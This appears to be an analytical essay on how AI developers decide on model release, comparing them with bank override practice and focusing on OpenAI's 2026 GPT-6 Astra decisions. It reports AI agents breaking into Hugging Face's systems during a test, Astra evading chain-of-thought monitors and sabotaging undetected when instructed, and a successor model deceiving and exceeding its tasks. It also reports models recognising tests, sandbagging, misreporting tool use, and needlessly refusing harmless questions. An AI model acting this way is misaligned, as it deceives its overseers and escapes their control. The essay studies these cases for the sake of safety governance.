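Because of this possibility, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. A later article, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

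The decision delayed training and required more computing power, though OpenAI was also reacting to a recent accident. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Because the accident and the threshold decision came close together, we can't tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down for the threshold alone.

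On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Some of the evidence was less clear than it looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's software into working attacks, but it had probably come across some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead.

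The staff therefore discounted the perfect score and built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two unknown flaws. The staff had good reason to distrust the perfect score because they knew a specific fact about how the model had produced it. They also replaced the score with a better measurement, which is more reliable than adjusting it by feel.

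OpenAI's experts then gave Astra two real targets and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to take control of a well-protected operating system.

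An outside company, Irregular, got somewhat different results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI's experts had tested two. Someone reading the definition more strictly might have kept the model at High and waited for more evidence. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, and the September tests supported its August suspicion. Those tests are a useful check but not an independent one, because OpenAI made both judgements and had already told the public what it suspected.

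### When tests stop telling models apart

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. A credit scorecard would have the same problem if it gave nearly every applicant the top score. OpenAI retired its earlier tests for High ability in cybersecurity because they were saturated, and it had similar trouble in biology.

The system card reports four tests for High ability in biology, all of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra's safety training sometimes caused it to refuse to answer, which lowers its score even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore also calculated scores that count every refusal as correct.

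| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above the threshold on three tests if refusals count as correct, but on only two if they don't. The difference comes from the 60-question multiple-choice test, where its scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Counting all 16 refusals as correct is generous, but Astra is also above the threshold if they are excluded, since it got 38 of the 44 questions it didn't refuse right, or 86%.

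OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated. Of the two remaining tests, Astra is above the threshold on one and below it on the other. The company treated the model as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory studies with people might eventually change that conclusion. This was a judgement about an unclear case, though most of the evidence supported the decision.

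OpenAI used people's judgement to set the test thresholds for the Critical level in biology. It kept one of its three earlier tests and added three new ones. In all four, a model predicts experimental results, such as how well a modified virus shell will package its contents. The company said thresholds were difficult to set for the new tests, and it drew on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

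Astra fell short on all four tests. On the test of virus shells it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the experts had favoured a threshold of 0.5, both models would have passed that test, though this alone wouldn't have made either of them Critical.

Setting a threshold differs from overriding one, just as setting a bank's cut-off differs from approving an applicant below it. Experts can set a threshold before anyone sees the model's scores, which makes it harder to favour a particular result. A developer that set its thresholds after seeing the scores could pass or fail any model it liked. Developers would help outsiders by publishing the date they set each threshold.

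Anthropic has used the opinions of its own staff more directly. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company had to address whether the model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so the company also surveyed 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

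These employees knew things that a test could miss. They had worked with the model on long and messy tasks and had seen where it failed. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and a different answer could have meant extra safeguards or a delay. The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with about 17% of staff disagreeing, because

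(1 − 0.17)^16 ≈ 0.05.

A vote doesn't establish what a model can do. A survey like this would be more useful if the employees made specific predictions, such as which tasks the model would complete unaided by a certain date. Anthropic could then check those predictions, as a bank checks an override against whether the borrower repaid.

Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because some versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that each question had only one right answer. It discovered this by reading records of how the models had approached the questions. It also corrected Astra's published scores on a health test after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly. The staff who caught these errors had access to more than the score, as did the hotline workers who could see a family's records when the child-risk software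 was broken.

### Deciding that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing the model's Critical rating. Under its framework, the company may release a Critical model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards met that standard.

This decision required more judgement than the rating, because no test score defines when safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's second version, objects that the section on safeguards against misuse leaves it very unclear how much assurance is enough. A developer can therefore rate a model's abilities strictly but judge its safeguards leniently, and the judgement about safeguards determines whether the model goes on sale.

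OpenAI did have evidence that its safeguards had improved. In tests that use tricks to get a model to help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra, but OpenAI also had software to detect misuse and limited who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. The company also imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face accident, with tempting targets unrelated to the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while Astra tried in none.

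OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could perform badly on purpose without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

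The UK's AI Security Institute found abilities that could make this worse. For example, Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade monitors and drew no conclusion about how easy it was to monitor overall.

OpenAI released Astra anyway. It reasoned that most of these results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor in other tests. This reasoning is plausible, but it relies heavily on the alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, which OpenAI itself listed among the limits of its evidence. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the decline in monitorability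 broke a binding rule, so the company was weighing one bad result against several good ones, not overriding a failed release requirement.

The outcome is easier to observe than if OpenAI had withheld Astra, because the public can see any serious misuse. But a clean record is weak evidence when the feared event is rare. If each release of this kind had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 35% chance that ten in a row caused none (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

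The safeguards also have drawbacks that are easier to measure. Astra needlessly refused 2.2% of a set of harmless biology questions, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same period, the model's safety score on the most dangerous biology requests rose from 0.943 to 0.998. A developer could use figures like these to decide whether stricter safeguards are worth the extra needless refusals, without waiting for a rare disaster.

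### A model that failed its tests

Less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. After a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

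OpenAI shelved a new AI model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown what the company considered a high level of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions. It also did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

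According to these reports, OpenAI acted on an unfavourable test result. In the GPT-4o decision, by contrast, good metrics outweighed people's doubts. The case also differs from the precautionary decisions about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, where the tests were inconclusive. Here the tests showed a decline from OpenAI's previous model on behaviour that the company had decided to take more seriously after the Hugging Face accident.

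We can't be sure that OpenAI was following a fixed rule. "The bar" could be a score that the company set in advance, or it could be the leadership's overall impression of the results, in which case the decision was a judgement that agreed with the tests. To know which, outsiders would need the pass mark and the date OpenAI chose it.

The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. But it gave up less than it might have, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, and so still had new models to sell. A developer with nothing else to offer and a rival about to overtake it would find it harder to follow its rules.

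A company might also be unusually strict in the months after an accident, like the bail judges who became stricter for a while after a violent case. If OpenAI's standard is stable, the company should turn down models with similar results even when the accident is no longer recent.

GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, so nobody can find out what it would have done in public. This is the selective labels problem again. If OpenAI later releases a corrected version and it behaves well, that won't show that the original would have been harmless. The company could learn something from the original's behaviour in controlled internal use, but it would supervise the model more closely than customers would.

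On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured safety documents as a condition for continuing any major training run of the kind the company had paused in August. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. These documents would make later review easier, because a reviewer could see which evidence the company relied on and whether it held up.

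### An outside reviewer's verdict

In most of these cases, the developer judged its own model. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, checked one such judgement in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded in the report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, was low.

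METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mostly for a different reason. It thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

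For a reviewer, the reason the risk is low matters more than whether the two organisations agreed. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve, but it might last longer if the safeguards are what keep the risk low. A loan officer has the same problem if he approves a loan because he trusts the borrower's business plan, and the borrower repays only because of an inheritance. The repayment gives the officer no reason to trust his judgement of the next plan.

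METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without inside access, a reviewer relying on system cards and other published documents would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Still, METR gave a second opinion about an uncertain risk and had no outcome to check it against. By reviewing an argument, METR can show that it is weak or that the evidence doesn't justify so much confidence in it, but not how often judgements like Anthropic's are correct.

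OpenAI has begun to give outsiders similar access. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If they could record their verdict on a model before learning the leadership's decision, the two sets of judgements would be independent, and later evidence could show which was better.

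## Which lessons from lending carry over to AI risk decisions

A bank can learn from its overrides because it makes thousands of similar loans and usually finds out within two years who repays. AI developers and government agencies have less evidence to learn from, because they make fewer decisions and the harm they fear most may never happen. But their tests and questionnaires are less proven than credit scores, so a person who disagrees with their results is more likely to be right.

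### Seven conditions compared

The table shows whether each condition makes the case for letting people override the result stronger or weaker than it is in lending.

| Condition | In lending | Risk tiers | Evaluation-based gates | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Thousands a year | Slightly weaker | Weaker | Much weaker |
| Speed and visibility of outcomes | Up to two years, for approved loans | Weaker | Stronger for common faults, weaker for rare ones | Much weaker |
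| Quality of the score | Based on thousands of past loans | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Information the score lacks | Some, mostly about little-known borrowers | Stronger | Stronger | Unclear |
| Incentives to approve | Strong if pay depends on volume | Weaker for loosening | Weaker for loosening | Weaker for loosening |
| Cost of errors | Limited to the loan | About the same | Weaker for loosening if nobody can undo the release | Much weaker for loosening |
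| Reaction to the test | Applicants can hide bad news | Stronger for tightening | Stronger for tightening | Stronger for tightening |

Among AI risk decisions, those about risk tiers come closest to lending in number of cases. In their 2025 inventories, US agencies reported 110 cases in which they set aside the presumption that an AI use was high-impact. That is enough to notice if officials were wrong half the time, but too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one, which takes about 430 cases in each group. A developer that made 20 release decisions a year would need more than 20 years to collect 430, and decisions about capability thresholds are even rarer.

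A court could identify its better bail judges only by tracking many decisions, and no AI developer makes enough releases to identify its better decision-makers the same way. That is a reason not to give people discretion on reputation alone. But the rules are unproven too, because there are also too few releases to show whether their thresholds are in the right place.

The outcomes of AI risk decisions vary more than those of lending decisions in when, or whether, they become visible. Users may notice a common fault in a chatbot within days, as they did when GPT-4o began flattering them, which is much faster than a loan default. Harm from a misclassified government system may stay hidden unless someone monitors the system. A threshold for biological weapons concerns a disaster that may never happen even if the model is dangerous.

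### How well evaluations predict behaviour after release

Developers can learn faster by checking predictions instead of decisions, because one release can produce many predictions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another AI model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They used the rate of each kind in these replies to predict its rate in real use.

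The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. They looked at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Where both methods applied, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, little better than chance. Difficult prompts may still show how a model copes with hard cases, but a gate based on them would poorly reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

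The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. On average, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But for behaviour that changed a lot, the simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. An employee who knew about such a difference would have had good reason to distrust the prediction, as Meehl's researcher did when he learned of the broken leg.

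No simulation of this size can rule out rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or less than 10%.

Safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, have other problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 of them and argues that the field neglects methods safety engineers have developed over decades. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes research in which many safety scores rose with general ability, so a model might score as safer just because it is more capable. Benchmarks also give conflicting results. Staff therefore have good reason to question any single result, but those who want to launch a model can also choose the benchmark that favors it.

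A high score on a test of dangerous abilities may not mean that the model would help someone cause harm. One of OpenAI's models, o3, outscored 94% of virology experts on problems in their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. Half could use leading AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

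The trial leaves open whether AI helped, because so few people finished that AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Still, the result shows that a model that outscores experts on a test may not enable beginners to complete the work. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 measured planning, not laboratory work.

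Experts did not predict the result well either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast it. Their median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would finish, but 5.2% did. The median was 40% among virologists and 16% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. The groups were small, so chance may explain the gap between their medians. Still, expert knowledge alone seems a weak reason to overrule a capability test, and relying on it here would have led to too much caution.

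Such trials are so slow that developers launched four new frontier models while this one was running. In METR's post, one of the trial's researchers proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use in between. This trial cost $1.9 million. According to the post, two leading biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

### When a model can recognise the test

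A loan applicant can hide debts, but the credit score is based mostly on what the applicant did before applying. A test of an AI model, however, measures how the model behaves during the test, so a model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests. This shows that tests are easy to recognise, but not that a model notices when it is taking one or changes its behaviour. Some evidence suggests that models do notice. In 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI, working with Apollo Research,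 reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Developers can look for signs that a model recognizes tests by comparing how often it mentions being tested during evaluations and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this check and warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Simulations based on real conversations also help, because GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness in them at rates much closer to those in real use.

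A model that behaves well only when tested will look safer at a release gate than it is. A model may also stay below a capability threshold by doing badly on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this sandbagging and says researchers have observed it in experiments. Both problems support overrides that make a decision stricter. When a questionnaire sets the risk tier, the company or department that fills it in, rather than the software, can skew the result by choosing favourable answers.

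### What people know and what they stand to gain

People often know things about an AI system that its score leaves out. An official may know that staff accept a tool's recommendations without reading the file, even though the questionnaire describes the tool as advisory. Testers can read transcripts and notice a fault that no test measures. This knowledge is the best argument for allowing overrides of risk tiers and release gates. The case for overriding capability thresholds is less clear, because few people have seen the kind of harm they are asked to predict.

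Incentives weaken the case for loosening in all three settings. When a bank paid loan officers by volume, they approved more bad loans. A provider that puts its product in a lower tier avoids the cost of complying with stricter rules, and a developer that releases a model can start selling it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they choose makes the final release decision and accepts any remaining risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). That person can weigh the whole company's interests but has a large stake in the launch.

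The cost of a mistake separates the three kinds of decision most clearly. In the worked backtest, the bank broke even at a default rate of 11.8%. The same calculation for a release is

break-even probability of disaster = gain / (gain + loss).

Suppose releasing a model now instead of later yields a gain of 1 if there is no disaster and a net loss of 1,000 if there is one. Releasing it now is worthwhile only if the added probability of disaster is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Justifying a looser capability threshold would require knowing that the risk is this small, and none of the evidence above allows such a precise estimate.

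Mistakes about risk tiers are usually more like a lender's mistakes. Benefits software placed in too low a tier might wrongly refuse thousands of people, which is serious, but the agency can reverse those decisions and pay what it owes. Someone with good evidence that a tier is wrong should therefore be able to lower it more easily than they could set aside a capability threshold.

### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

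European banking rules already restrict staff more when they lower a model's risk estimate than when they raise it. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), written for banks that use their own risk models, set no limit on how far staff may raise an estimate. A similar rule for AI would leave staff fairly free to hold back a system that had passed its tests, but require strong evidence and senior approval to release one that had failed.

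The proposal rests on four premises:

- Wrongly releasing a system does more harm than wrongly holding it back.
- The people who decide lean towards release.
- Tests tend to make systems look safer than they are.
- A delay is easier to undo than a release.

The premise about harm is strong for capability thresholds and weaker for risk tiers. The premise about people's leanings fits loan officers paid by volume, but not the South African officers who had an incentive to avoid risk and refused good borrowers. A safety team that is blamed for every harmful release but never for a needless delay would probably delay safe releases for the same reason.

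Models that recognise tests may look safer than they are, while the laboratory trial suggests that biology tests can make models look more dangerous than they are. Whether a developer can undo a release depends on how it released the model. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies.

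The banking rule is also a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. When an analyst lowers a company's rating, the bank usually keeps the loan and can later see whether she was too cautious. Holding back an AI system is more like refusing an applicant, because no one sees what would have happened otherwise.

One objection to the proposal is that delay can cause harm. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief period in which AI can help them find and fix security flaws before attackers widely gain the same abilities. If so, holding back a model that is good at cybersecurity could leave people exposed. OpenAI benefits commercially from this argument, but it could still be right. Precautions also have drawbacks. For example, OpenAI's monitoring uses computing power, and Astra refuses some harmless biology questions. In its post, METR expects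 such refusals to matter more as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

Tightening overrides also cannot be scored, because an unreleased system has no record in use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes making named people responsible for AI decisions, mentions a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients. A safety reviewer who objected to every release would have a similarly good record, and the developer would never learn which of her objections were right.

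Finally, staff can get around a one-way rule. Officers at a European bank gave favourable answers to a questionnaire instead of asking for an override, and US agencies relabelled AI systems more readily than they waived safeguards. A developer's staff might likewise choose an easier test or move the pass mark. To prevent this, the developer could count any change to a test or pass mark as an override if it alters the result for a model already under review. Staff could also write lax rules from the start, reasoning that someone can tighten them later, and this would be harder to detect.

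The objections about delay and scoring apply mainly to holds that last indefinitely. A better rule might make it easy to stop a release briefly but hard to keep it stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line without fear of punishment. They also suggest letting an outside supervisor order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend. A hold on an AI model could similarly end after two or three weeks unless a new test supported it. That would limit the delay caused by a false alarm and provide a result for scoring the hold.

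This version suits capability thresholds best, because an error there could be catastrophic. For ordinary release gates, the two directions should differ less if the developer can quickly withdraw the model. For risk tiers, the agency could reasonably ask for similar evidence in both directions, provided that it keeps monitoring systems it moves to a lower tier. None of the lending studies tested a one-way rule, so this conclusion rests only on the comparison of conditions.

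### What an AI override record would need

Banking rules supply most of the necessary fields. Under the EBA's guidelines, banks should record the size of each override, the reason, the date, and who made and approved it. Where possible, staff should choose the reason from a fixed list. The EU law behind the guidelines also requires banks to analyse how each person's overrides turned out, according to an EBA Q&A page.

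One bank describes how to tell whether overrides went too far. Suppose a model puts the default risk of a group of companies at 4%, and analysts lower it to 2%. If 3% default, the analysts were right to lower the estimate but lowered it too much. The bank can see this only if it kept both the model's estimate and the analysts' estimate.

Some AI rules already require written reasons, but such reasons are hard to prove wrong unless they include a prediction. The US memorandum requires written reasons for waivers, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers covered by certain EU rules must explain in a report why they went ahead with a release.

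Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to complete a record before they act on a decision. It would name the person who decided, describe any challenge and the decider's answer, and state whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the idea. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes an example of such a software record, for an equipment fault. A reviewer rejected one argument and added that a new sensor had not fixed the problem. The score for a faulty sensor as the cause then fell from 0.91 to −1.02, and the record kept both scores, the reasons and a reference to the evidence.

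An AI override record should start with the original result, the version of the test and the date when the developer set the pass mark. Otherwise someone could later change the test so that the decision no longer looks like an override. The record should also have separate reason codes for a new fact, a faulty test, a different weighing of the same facts, and a goal the test doesn't cover. Evidence from lending suggests that overrides based on new facts are the most promising, and separate codes would let reviewers check whether this is also true of AI.

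The record also needs a dated prediction that someone else can check. Its form depends on the decision:

| Decision | Example of a prediction | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Move benefits software to a lower risk tier | Appeals will reverse fewer than 2% of its decisions by 30 June | Appeal records, compared with those of higher-tier systems |
| Release a chatbot that failed a test for flattery | It will flatter users in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in its first month | The same measurement before and after release |
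| Apply stronger safeguards to a model that scored below a biology threshold | It will pass a harder test of laboratory skills by 30 June | A re-test by people who don't know the prediction |

The person who decides whether to launch an AI system should have no bonus, shares or promotion that depends on the launch. That is difficult when the chief executive has the final say. As a compromise, an independent reviewer could record a verdict first, and the chief executive could explain any disagreement in writing. However, the reviewer may lean towards caution if harmful releases damage her reputation and needless delays don't, so the developer should score her predictions as well.

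When disasters are too rare to count, the record needs other evidence in place of outcomes, such as a later re-test of the model's abilities. Incidents and near misses provide more data, but a rise in reports may only mean that people are looking harder. In a blind second review, another expert sees the same evidence without knowing what the first decided. If the two often disagree, at least one is unreliable, but if they agree, they may both be making the same mistake.

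Outside reviewers will estimate a model's misbehavior more accurately if they have inside access to recent user conversations. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with an older public collection, their simulation still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But its estimates of how often models would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 when it used the recent conversations.

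Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a review should judge how someone made a decision, not how it turned out. That is fair for a single case, since a careful decision can end badly. But a developer should also measure how accurate people's predictions are over many cases. If it judged only the process, it would never find out that a reviewer who worked carefully and documented decisions well was usually wrong.

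### A sample entry

In this invented entry, a reviewer holds back a model that passed its test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 4 January 2027, one week before the planned release |
| Rule | Release if the model exceeds its instructions in less than 1% of test tasks (pass mark set in October 2026) |
| Original result | 0.4%, a pass |
| Override | Tightening: hold the release for three weeks |
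| Reason code | Faulty test |
| Evidence | The model mentioned being tested in 12% of test tasks, but in only 0.02% of tasks in internal use |
| Reviewer's prediction | 75% chance that the rate will be above 1% in a re-test based on real tasks |
| Test team's prediction | 20% chance of the same result |
| Decider | A named reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch |
| Objection | The head of product expects the delay to cost two large contracts |
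| End of hold | 25 January 2027, unless the re-test supports extending it |
| Outcome, added later | 1.8% of 10,000 tasks, so the hold continues |

The developer can score both predictions with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The reviewer scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.06, and the test team scores (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64. If the re-test had found a rate below 1%, the reviewer would have scored 0.56 and the test team 0.04.

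The developer can learn whether this override was right even though the model wasn't released, whereas a bank rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. But the developer also needs to re-test models that nobody held back, for comparison. Suppose that over several years re-tests find a problem in 6 of 10 models that reviewers held and 5 of 10 that they let through. The reviewers have shown little skill at choosing which models to hold, and the original test is missing problems in about half of all models, so the developer should replace the test before giving reviewers more power. If re-tests instead find a problem in 6 of the 10 held models but only 1 of the other 10, the reviewers probably know something that the test misses, since luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in their favour only about 3% of the time.
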